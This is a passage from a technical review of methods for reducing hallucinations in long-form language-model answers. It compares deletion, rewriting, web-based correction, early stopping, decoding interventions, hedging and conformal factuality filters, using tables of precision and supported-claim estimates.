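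### How much the judged errors fell

Three other model-based judges listed any unsupported spans in the original and repaired answers. An answer with at least one such span counted as hallucinatory. The table shows the percentage of hallucinatory answers, and some cells are calculated from the differences the team reports.

| Judge | Original | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
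| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

With Qwen as the judge, deletion lowered the rate by 39.2 points and rewriting lowered it by 28.4. The reductions were 26.1 and 20.9 points with Llama, and only 4.3 and 1.5 with Gemma. The repairs ranked in the same order with all three judges, but the reduction with Qwen was about nine times the reduction with Gemma for deletion and nearly 19 times for rewriting.

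The Qwen figures need extra caution because the same model served as judge and verifier. Deletion removes claims the model had already rejected as verifier, so it should flag less as judge. The judges also agreed poorly with the human labels. Of the 176 original answers in which annotators had marked nothing, Qwen labelled only 25.6% clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

Deletion has another advantage on this measure: one unsupported span fails an answer, so an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. As a rough model, suppose Qwen flags each claim independently and with the same probability. A failure rate of 93.6% on answers averaging 8.7 claims then implies a probability of about 27% per claim. Deleting 38% of the claims at random would lower the failure rate to about 82%, which would account for about 12 points of the 39-point drop.

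Rewriting keeps more claims than deletion does, and by the same calculation, shortening alone would give it a rate of about 89%. So length could explain about 7 points of the 11-point gap between deletion and rewriting under Qwen, and the whole gap under Llama. The real effect of length is probably smaller, because some answers are much more error-prone than others. But the ranking of the repairs is still weak evidence that rewritten claims are worse than the claims deletion keeps.

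The benefit also varied by task. Under Qwen, deletion lowered the failure rate by about 48 points on news summaries and questions but by 34 on the Yelp descriptions, which make up 63% of the sample.

### What happened to individual claims

The earlier claim about an arrest and a prison term was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports only the second half, but deletion removed that half along with the date. Source substitution produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

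The two longer repairs are clearly better here, but neither corrects the date, and both work as more precise deletions. Full deletion lost the prison term because the splitter had left two pieces of information in one claim. This probably happened often. RAGTruth answers average 131 words and 8.7 claims, so a typical claim is about 15 words long, much longer than the atomic claims used for FActScore. With a finer splitter, deletion would remove less correct information.

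Source substitution failed badly on a restaurant description. It replaced the claim that the ambiance was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is faithful because it came from the source, but it doesn't describe the ambiance. The acceptance check tests whether the new text is supported, but not whether it is about the same subject. This is the same kind of topic substitution as in the Washington biography, and the retention figures count it as kept content.

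Rewriting shortened that claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual." In a third example, the answer told the user to scroll to the "Default browser" section of a settings page, and rewriting corrected the name to "Web browser". Source substitution also fixed the name but copied in an awkward "Step 4". The study doesn't report how many of the 913 accepted rewrites were corrections like this and how many only narrowed the claim.

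### What false alarms cost

The team checked the verifier against the human labels for the 6,921 claims they could match to positions in the text. Annotators had marked errors in 1,206 of these claims, and the verifier flagged 1,035 of those, a recall of 0.86. But it also flagged 1,549 claims that annotators had not marked, for a total of 2,584, so its precision was only 0.40.

If the human labels are right, 60% of the deleted claims were supported. That is lower than the original share of 82.6%, so deletion raised the supported share of the remaining claims to 96.1%. But the number of supported claims fell by 27%, from 5,715 to 4,166. With K set to the original average of 7.6 matched claims per answer, estimated F1@K fell from 0.83 to 0.74. Deletion removed about 1.5 supported claims for every unsupported one, so by the earlier measure of reader value it is worthwhile only if an unsupported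 claim does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a supported one does good.

A lower threshold would have avoided part of this loss. At 0.10, the verifier flags 451 fewer unmarked claims and misses only 83 more marked ones. The verifier's confidence was also much lower on some tasks than on others, so the fixed threshold sent 49.6% of the claims in question answering to repair, compared with 34.3% in news summaries.

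The system also edited 147 of the 176 answers without marked errors (83.5%). Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer, about 395 in all, and left 74.6% of the group's text. Most of the false alarms must therefore have come from answers that contained a marked error elsewhere. A better detector would not have prevented those false alarms, because the verifier picked the wrong claims within answers that needed repair.

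Rewriting limited the damage, keeping 90.0% of the text in answers that had no marked errors. After a false alarm, deletion removes the whole claim, while a rewrite may preserve most of it. But a rewrite can also turn a correct claim into an error. In the cardiology audit described earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 76 rejected claims remained in the final answers, and 27 of those had been correct before the system rewrote them. The Leiden acceptance check, which rejected 773 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites, should prevent some of this harm.

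Some of the 1,549 apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, reviewed 1,546 RAGTruth test answers for which a language model's labels differed from the original ones. They found unsupported text in 676 answers originally labelled clean, nearly 40% of all such answers in the test set. For example, one summary listed 100 passengers and 5 crew as ill, while the source listed 95 passengers and 5 crew.

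If half of the unmarked claims that the verifier flagged were really unsupported, deletion removed about 1,810 unsupported claims and 775 supported ones. Deletion would then be worthwhile even if the harm from an unsupported claim were only half the benefit of a supported one. The Leiden team says it can't tell from its data whether the edits to apparently clean answers removed missed errors or damaged good text.

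The team didn't ask readers which version they preferred, or measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent. The detector came from the best of five training runs, and a detector from an average run would probably have selected more clean answers for repair. The team presents the three repairs as a trade-off between faithfulness and retained content, and recommends none of them.

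### FactCorrector adds supported claims

Huang's survey recommends that tests of revision methods report both the newly supported claims and whether the revision kept the original's supported content. The FactCorrector paper contains enough figures to estimate the first, and a small human study measured the second.

FactCorrector also repairs finished answers, but it searches the web for evidence, so it can supply facts that were not in the original prompt. It splits the answer into claims and retrieves up to three Google results for each. It then builds a graph of which claims and results support or contradict each other, and uses it to estimate the probability that each claim is true. Claims below 0.5 count as false, and those at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A language model then rewrites the answer using the flagged claims and the evidence connected to them.

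Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on three sets of answers. The first contains explanations from VELI5, a dataset based on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with many deliberately false answers added. The second contains ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, and the third contains answers to history questions from another Reddit forum. The estimates below are average precision multiplied by average claim count. The published claim counts are whole numbers, so differences of less than about one claim mean little.

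| Test set | Model | Claims | Precision | Supported (est.) | Unsupported (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5 | Mixtral 8x22B | 8 → 15 | 0.70 → 0.93 | 5.6 → 14.0 | 2.4 → 1.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 11 → 19 | 0.78 → 0.97 | 8.6 → 18.4 | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| | Granite 4.0 Small | 8 → 10 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 5.9 → 9.3 | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 8 → 15 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 5.0 → 12.6 | 3.0 → 2.4 |
| Biographies | Mixtral 8x22B | 14 → 18 | 0.64 → 0.87 | 9.0 → 15.7 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
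| | Llama 3.3 70B | 18 → 21 | 0.65 → 0.91 | 11.7 → 19.1 | 6.3 → 1.9 |
| | Granite 4.0 Small | 18 → 17 | 0.72 → 0.90 | 13.0 → 15.3 | 5.0 → 1.7 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 16 → 28 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 9.0 → 21.0 | 7.0 → 7.0 |
| History | Mixtral 8x22B | 17 → 18 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 14.3 → 15.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 20 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 18.7 → 18.4 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| | Granite 4.0 Small | 17 → 15 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 15.1 → 13.5 | 1.9 → 1.5 |
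| | GPT-OSS 120B | 18 → 22 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 12.4 → 14.7 | 5.6 → 7.3 |

On VELI5 and the biographies, supported claims increased with all four models, which deletion alone can't achieve. Unsupported claims fell in seven of the eight comparisons and stayed level in the other. On the history questions, the original answers were already more accurate, so there was little to gain, and Granite's answers lost more supported claims than unsupported ones.

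The model in each row both made the corrections and scored them, so the same ChatGPT biographies score anywhere from 0.56 to 0.72 before correction. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if this score rises, so random scoring errors can make a revision look better than it is. The other correction methods in the paper don't have this advantage.

The retrieved evidence may matter more than the claim-by-claim feedback. The LLM2 baseline used only documents retrieved for the whole question. On the Llama biographies, it reached about 26.0 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, compared with 19.1 and 1.9 for FactCorrector. It did worse with Granite, leaving about 4.8 unsupported claims to FactCorrector's 1.7. Rewriting without any evidence was much worse. GPT-OSS expanded the biographies to 36 claims, and precision fell from 0.56 to 0.33.

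### Corrected, lost and added claims

The human study covered 30 VELI5 answers, with an average of 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. Annotators judged that FactCorrector had corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims. It had fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones, partly preserved 9.2% and lost 27.7%. On average, it corrected roughly 1.6 errors and lost roughly 1.2 correct claims per answer.

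So supported claims rise on net despite a substantial loss of original claims. Corrected and preserved claims total between four and five per answer, while the VELI5 estimates above range from 9 to 18 supported claims per answer after correction. If the 30 answers are typical, at least half of the supported claims in the new answers are additions.

Some of the losses probably came from changing statements that were already correct. In a separate test, the team gave FactCorrector 100 true statements, each with one document that supported it and one that contradicted it. According to an automatic judge, the output kept the original meaning for 87% of the statements with Mixtral, 78% with Granite, 66% with GPT-OSS and 60% with Llama. The planted misinformation makes this a hard test, but conflicting search results are also common on the web.

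The additions help only if they answer the question. In one VELI5 example, a user asks what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarized. The original answer wrongly says no rainbow would form. The correction says one would still form and its appearance "might change", but most of the text explains how ordinary rainbows polarize light and how they look through polarized sunglasses. It never describes the rainbow the user asked about, yet its F1@K is 0.97.

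Another question is how Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous. The original answer said that he used his real name and often appeared in public. The correction says that Nakamoto used a pseudonym, communicated by email and online forums, and gave no interviews. It fixes the error and answers the question in a few sentences. Its F1@K is 0.32.

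## Shorter answers: early stopping and tests at a fixed length

FactCorrector usually lengthened answers, but many other methods shorten them. A shorter answer tends to be more precise even if the method corrects nothing, because a language model's earlier claims are usually more accurate than its later ones. Suppose 90% of a model's first ten claims are true, 70% of the next ten and 50% of the last ten. Precision is then 90% after ten claims, 80% after twenty and 70% after thirty. Stopping at ten instead of thirty raises precision by 20 percentage points but cuts true claims from 21 to 9.

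Researchers can find out how much of a method's gain comes from shorter answers by testing early stopping on its own, or by comparing corrected and uncorrected answers of the same length.

### Stopping before the errors

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how often models write correct facts first and incorrect ones later, a pattern they call semantic drift. They had Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies, averaging 44 facts each, and labelled the facts with an adapted version of FActScore. For a biography with N facts, a split after the first k facts scores

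½ × (share of the first k facts that are supported + share of the other N − k that are unsupported)

and the biography's drift score is the highest value over all splits. It is 1 if every correct fact comes before every incorrect one. The average was 0.78, and the other models they tested, including GPT-4, scored between 0.76 and 0.80.

Even facts in random order would usually score above 0.5, because the formula picks the best split. The team therefore compared each biography with random reorderings of its facts, and more than 40% showed significant drift. Drift often began early, with the best split falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of the biographies.

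They then tried several stopping rules. One stops at the true drift point, which requires the labels, so it serves only as a reference. Another stops as soon as the token that ends a text is among the model's five or ten most probable next tokens. A third samples three more biographies, scores each sentence by how poorly it matches them, and stops when this score has risen a set percentage above the first sentence's. The estimates below multiply precision by the number of facts.

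| Version | Facts | Precision | Supported (est.) | Unsupported (est.) | F1@20 (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 43.9 | 44.6 | 19.6 | 24.3 | 0.61 |
| Stop at true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Stop when end token is in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 0.49 |
| Stop when end token is in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| Stop when inconsistency is up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 0.61 |
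| Stop when inconsistency is up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 0.54 |
| Stop when inconsistency is up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| Resample sentences, no stopping | 40.2 | 53.3 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 0.70 |

Every stopping rule raises precision, by 13 to 37 points, but none raises F1@20. Even stopping at the true drift point removes 58% of the correct facts along with 92% of the incorrect ones. The F1 result depends heavily on K, since at K = 10 stopping at the drift point scores about 0.82 and the full biography 0.62. Clipping to ten sentences in the Chain-of-Verification paper gained only 1.4 points, but it left far more text than these rules do.

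The shorter versions may still be better to read. The full biographies contained more unsupported facts than supported ones, so by the earlier measure of reader value, stopping at the drift point is worthwhile if an unsupported fact does about half as much harm as a supported fact does good. The same is true of the 50% inconsistency rule, which needs no labels.

In the last row, the model writes five versions of each sentence and uses the consistency signal to keep the one that best matches the sampled biographies. By these estimates, the resulting biographies have about 2 more supported facts and 5.5 fewer unsupported ones. Choosing between sentences therefore makes better use of the signal than deciding when to stop, but by the team's figures it takes roughly 40 times as much computation as writing the biography once.

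Spataru and colleagues also let the model send questions to a separate question-answering system while it wrote. Allowing one question per biography left precision roughly unchanged. Allowing unlimited questions cut the text to 19 facts at 54% precision and produced 54 biographies with no facts, partly because the model couldn't handle the other system's mistakes.

### Why later claims are less accurate

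*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested a more accurate model, GPT-4o, by changing only the number of words requested. In biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages obscure how early accuracy drops. If the number of claims is proportional to length, and the longer biographies include everything in the shorter ones, then the second hundred words were about 90% accurate and the last three hundred about 89%, so most of the decline comes right after the first hundred words. Asking for 100 words instead of 500 would raise precision by 4 points but lose nearly four fifths of the true claims.

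The paper tests three explanations for the decline. One is error propagation, where an early mistake leads to later ones. The team marked each claim as right or wrong and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between adjacent claims, and close to zero between claims further apart. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the text was 91.2% with the planted errors and 90.8% without them. A wrong birth date is a fairly mild test, though, since little in a biography depends on it.

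Another explanation is that models become less accurate when they have more text to take into account. In one test, GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The length of the first section changed the precision of the second by at most about 0.3 points.

The remaining explanation was fact exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Across all the prompts, both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics per answer, for example 88.3% against 86.0% for early life and career. The paper's conclusion that exhaustion is the main cause is based on one model, and only on its outputs, because the researchers could not inspect the facts stored in GPT-4o.

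A later study, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), found more clustering of errors. It compared how often a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one. In answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

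The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. The correlation in the GPT-4o experiment roughly corresponds to the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. For Qwen3 8B, the rates are 50% and 29%, a difference of 0.21. This is about twice the GPT-4o correlation but still modest, and it is almost the same for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. The ratio grows with model size mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same subject, so a gap in the model's knowledge could produce several errors in a row without one causing the next.

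The claim in the paper's title also depends on ratios. On LongFact++, a set of prompts for long answers, the estimated error rate of Qwen3 32B rises from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, an increase of more than 150%. For the smallest model, it rises from 63% to about 72%. The large model's accuracy falls more, but it is still far more reliable at every point. Both models are less accurate later in an answer, so shortening answers should raise precision in these newer models too.

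### Judges that penalize extra detail

Some of the apparent benefit of shortening comes from the judge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) took 140 answers that two human annotators had both marked as free of hallucination. They had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer to its core only by deleting words. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

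A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged both versions and wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the short ones (23.2%). This drop of 29.7 points would look like a large reduction in hallucination, although the annotators had found nothing false to remove. For example, GPT-5 mini flagged an original answer that correctly named Melbourne as the city the River Yarra flows through and added that it is the capital of Victoria, when the reference answer was just "Melbourne".

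The judge's instructions explain much of this. The judge had to decide whether the short reference supported the answer, so any true addition could count as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues also told the same judge to flag only contradictions and false details. On their full set of 900 answers, this lowered the share of sound answers it flagged from 53% to 11% without shortening any answers.

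FActScore usually checks claims against the subject's Wikipedia page, which can cause a similar problem. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but this fact appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. Annotators with full internet access checked 786 biographical claims for *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. FActScore agreed with them on 70% of the claims, and a checker that also searched Google agreed on 89%. As answers get longer and move on to side details, more of their true claims may be missing from the subject's page.

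Better instructions don't remove the effect of length entirely. The three best judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the main human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. These disagreements can go in either direction, so they make comparisons between short and long answers less reliable but don't always favour the short ones.

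### What a fixed length rules out

If two answers have the same length, a difference in precision can't come from one stopping earlier. But they may still differ in how many claims they make, since one 200-word biography may contain 25 and another only 12. In the two-topic condition of the fact-exhaustion experiment, GPT-4o wrote about the same pair of topics twice, in opposite orders, so the two answers probably repeated many facts. This condition was more precise than the other, but it probably had fewer distinct facts in the same number of words.

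Tests at a fixed length should therefore also count claims, though even the two measures together can miss vaguer wording, which the next section covers. Chakrabarti reports length and claim count for an experiment on correcting text during decoding.

The method runs a larger model alongside the one that is writing:

1. For each candidate token x, it computes how much more probable the small model considers x than the larger model does: δ(x) = log p_small(x) − log p_large(x).
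2. It watches for positions where the small model gives the larger model's favourite token unusually little probability, meaning a gap at least two standard deviations above average.
3. Starting there, or one or two tokens later, it changes the small model's probabilities for two tokens to

q(x) ∝ p_small(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average of δ under the small model. The method sets λ so that the variance of δ falls to a chosen fraction, such as a half or three quarters, and ν so that its average stays at μ. In effect, it favours tokens on which the two models disagree by a typical amount.

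For example, suppose the small model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and the larger model gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Reducing the variance to three quarters of its original value changes the small model's probabilities to about 0.35, 0.64 and 0.01. The second token, to which both models give similar probabilities, gains and the other two lose. The third nearly disappears, although the larger model gives it three times the probability that the small one does. Chakrabarti designed the method this way so that it would not simply pass on the larger model's answers. Like Integrative Decoding and DESCAPE, the rule may also favour general words, since both models could easily give those similar probabilities.

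The table compares ordinary decoding with the best setting for each model. All the answers ran to about 256 tokens, the limit for the experiment.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Claims per answer | Supported (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% → 21.6% | 6.7 → 6.2 | 3.1 → 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% → 11.9% | 8.3 → 7.9 | 4.5 → 7.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% → 39.4% | 7.7 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 4.4 |
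| Qwen3 4B | 37.4% → 21.9% | 8.5 → 8.2 | 5.3 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.6% → 12.8% | 8.5 → 7.7 | 5.5 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.9% → 8.8% | 8.3 → 8.6 | 6.4 → 7.8 |

The unsupported share fell by 35% to 74%, while the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Deletion can't explain this. Qwen3 8B made about 0.8 fewer claims per answer, and if all of those had been unsupported, the rate would have fallen only to about 27%. On these estimates, supported claims rose on all six models. (The estimates are rough, because the rates cover only the part of the answer after the intervention.)

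The control for content is weaker than the control for length. A 256-token answer has about eight counted claims, roughly one per 30 tokens, so it could lose many details without changing the count. The checker also left out claims it couldn't label true or false, which may include some that had become too vague to check. Chakrabarti describes the new answers as equally informative, but the evidence is the claim count and a measure of how varied the wording is, and neither measures how specific the claims are.

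The size of the effect is uncertain too. The OLMo and Qwen results come from 20 to 23 answers each, and the best setting for each model was chosen after the results were known. Chakrabarti presents the gains as an upper limit. Some of the benefit may come from the larger model's better knowledge. On the full LongFact++ set, 75% of Qwen3 32B's claims had support, compared with 59% to 69% for the three Qwen models it guided here. The experiment doesn't include the larger models' own answers, so the guided models can't be compared with them. One check does support the explanation. On the OLMo and Qwen models, settings meant to increase the variance of δ left the unsupported share about the same or raised it, so disturbing the text was not enough to lower it.

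A related test lacks that check. It changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, and 21% to 60% of the second claims became supported. But each pair was in the test because its second claim was unsupported, so almost any change would have given the model another chance to write something true. In Qwen3 8B's ordinary mixed answers, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 61% to 67% with the intervention. The higher rate may be due to test prompts that were harder than average, but without another comparison the result is weak evidence about the method.

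### Image captions under a token limit

In image captioning, researchers can measure recall against a list of the objects in each picture. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tried to stop LLaVA 1.5 from mentioning objects that aren't there. They found 32 attention heads linked to such errors and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for those heads. During decoding, they also lowered the scores of object words whenever the heads put less than 8% of their attention on the image. This penalty is mild and, at its maximum, cuts an object word's odds by a little more than half.

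On 400 images, the share of captions with at least one false object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. Average length fell from 61.1 words to 29.6, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. If each object appears once per caption, then for every 100 objects in the images, the captions lost about 8 correct mentions and 7 false ones. F1 calculated with this recall fell from about 0.81 to 0.79. In one example, the new caption of a kitchen keeps the refrigerator and drops an oven that wasn't there.

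Recall fell by only a tenth while length halved, so much of the lost text must have been repetition or details other than objects. Neither the error score nor recall counts such details.

Sandhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. Each cell gives the share of captions with a false object, followed by the average number of words.

| Token limit | Original model | Decoding penalty only | Adapter and penalty |
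|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0%, 49.5 words | 26.8%, 49.3 words | 21.5%, 27.9 words |
| 80 | 36.5%, 60.8 words | 31.0%, 62.1 words | 23.0%, 29.6 words |
| 128 | 51.3%, 84.2 words | 49.3%, 83.9 words | 21.5%, 43.7 words |

The full method does better at every token limit, and its advantage grows from 23% to 58%. But a token limit sets only a maximum length, and the full method's captions were about half as long as the original model's at every limit. The advantage grows partly because the original model writes more and makes more errors as the limit rises.

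Comparing captions across limits gives a closer match in length. The full method's captions at 128 tokens average 43.7 words, and the original model's at 64 tokens average 49.5. Of the full method's captions, 21.5% contain a false object, compared with 28.0% of the original model's. The share of false mentions is 9.2% compared with 10.7%, a difference within the original model's margin of error. This match isn't perfect either, because the limit cut off many of the original model's captions, but it suggests that much of the 58% comes from length.

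Most of the shortening came from the adapter. Its training rewarded human-written captions, which are shorter than LLaVA's own. The decoding penalty alone kept captions at their original length and gained much less. In the main test, it lowered the share of captions with a false object from 37.0% to 31.0%, but it did not significantly lower the share of false mentions (15.6% to 14.1%). Two published decoding-time methods, SPIN and VCD, also kept captions close to their original length at all three limits, and neither clearly reduced the share of false mentions.

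## Hedging, vaguer wording and declining to answer

A model can make a doubtful claim vaguer, decline to make it, or keep it and add a hedge, as in "Yo-Yo Ma was possibly born in 1951", but none of these edits supplies the right fact.

### What a scorer does with a hedge

The effect of a hedge depends on the claim extractor. The extractor may drop the hedge, so that the checker receives "Ma was born in 1951" and marks it false as before. It may keep the hedge, so that the checker has to classify "Ma was possibly born in 1951" as supported or unsupported by a source giving 1955. Or it may discard the claim as too indefinite to check.

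Suppose a model hedges six claims in the earlier 20-claim answer (12 true, 8 false), four of them false and two true.

| Treatment of the six hedged claims | Supported (S) | Total (T) | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges dropped | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hedges kept, all six accepted | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hedges kept, none accepted | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claims discarded | 10 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

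The same text can score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the scoring rule, so anyone testing a hedging method needs to report which rule they used. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, note that factuality pipelines often don't account for hedging. They describe a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds. A vaguer claim commits the speaker to a larger set, and declining to answer rules out no worlds at all.

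### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the user choose how often an answer may contain a false claim, and then cut each answer far enough to meet that target. The method edits a finished draft without retraining the model:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt and splits its answer into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same prompt. Each claim gains a point for every answer that supports it and loses one for every answer that contradicts it. GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
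3. The method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into a new text. If none remain, it replies that it doesn't know enough.

The threshold comes from a set of n answers whose claims people have already labelled. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest threshold that would leave no false claim. It sorts these n values, and for a target error rate α it takes the one in position

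⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 49 labelled answers and an error rate of 20%, that is the 40th. If a new answer comes from the same distribution, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions among the others. The chance that the 40th value is high enough is therefore at least 40 in 50, or 80%.

The guarantee covers whole answers, so it is much stricter than factual precision. If each claim had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, only 36% of 20-claim answers would be free of errors.

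Removing claims that score below a threshold can also remove many true ones. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and only the one scoring 3 is false. Any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the two true claims that score lower.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies contained no false claims. Raising that share to about 80% required removing around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, the set of Google queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points. On maths problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

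Removing half of a biography's claims usually means losing true ones. If a biography has ten claims and eight are true, deleting five removes at least three true claims. The paper's theory allows any series of progressively less specific answers, but the experiments only delete claims. The result can still read as vaguer, because the deleted details were separate claims. GPT-4's biography of the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori gave a birth date and named several roles. The filtered version says he is an actor and voice actor known for his work in anime and video games. For an athlete named Luis Guillermo Rivera, filtering removed every claim, and the new text recommends a search engine.

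The guarantee is an average over prompts, so an 80% rate could combine 95% on famous people with 65% on obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

### Guarantees met by empty answers

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much this matters when a model answers from retrieved documents. They used 60 questions from each of three sets and repeatedly split each 60 into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows percentages for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets.

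| Questions | Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Kept claims with support | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 87.1 | 70.3 |
| | 90 | 32.0 | 19.7 | 88.0 | 73.9 |
| | 95 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| TriviaQA | 80 | 92.6 | 81.4 | 89.6 | 80.7 |
| | 90 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 93.7 | 89.5 |
| | 95 | 48.4 | 31.1 | 96.9 | 95.1 |

On Natural Questions, the method met its 95% target, with 96.4% of responses counted as fully supported, but that figure includes questions it declined to answer. About 90 of every 100 questions got no answer, six or seven got a fully supported answer, and about three got an answer with an unsupported claim. Without the filter, at least 55 of every 100 answers were fully supported in every setting the study tested.

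Tightening the target from 80% to 95% improved results almost entirely by producing more empty answers. Among nonempty answers, the rate of full support rose by only 1.4 points, and the share of kept claims with support fell. On TriviaQA, by contrast, the remaining answers became more reliable, although more than half of the questions got no answer at the strictest target.

The scoring rule may explain the poor result. It multiplies how closely a claim's wording matches a retrieved passage by how closely that passage matches the question, so a claim with the wrong year may score about as high as one with the right year. The small calibration set makes the problem worse. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 30 values, so a single false claim with a high score can set it for every answer.

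The filter also removes much of a newer model's supported content. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna, which controlled whether to run another search. On Natural Questions, 65.3% of its unfiltered answers were fully supported. After filtering at the 95% target, only 17.2% of answers had any content, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. That is about 15 fully supported answers per 100 questions, and two with an error. If the earlier measure of reader value is applied to whole answers, the filter is worthwhile when an answer with an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a fully supported one does good. On TriviaQA, the filter kept 43.2% of Luna's claims and left some answer to 51.2% of the questions. Both studies are small, and each model labelled its own claims.

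The guarantee also depends on calibration data that resemble the answers being filtered. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to the output of smaller models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data as well could restore the target rate, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

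Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test of content loss, in which a filter can't score well by returning nothing. They measure how often the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question, counting only questions for which the unfiltered answer did.

### Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* keeps every claim but makes uncertain ones less specific. For each question, it samples 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the groups closest to it. For the date of Brexit, if the most common answer is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the chosen groups and excludes the rest. The method uses labelled questions to set how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach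 a given accuracy.

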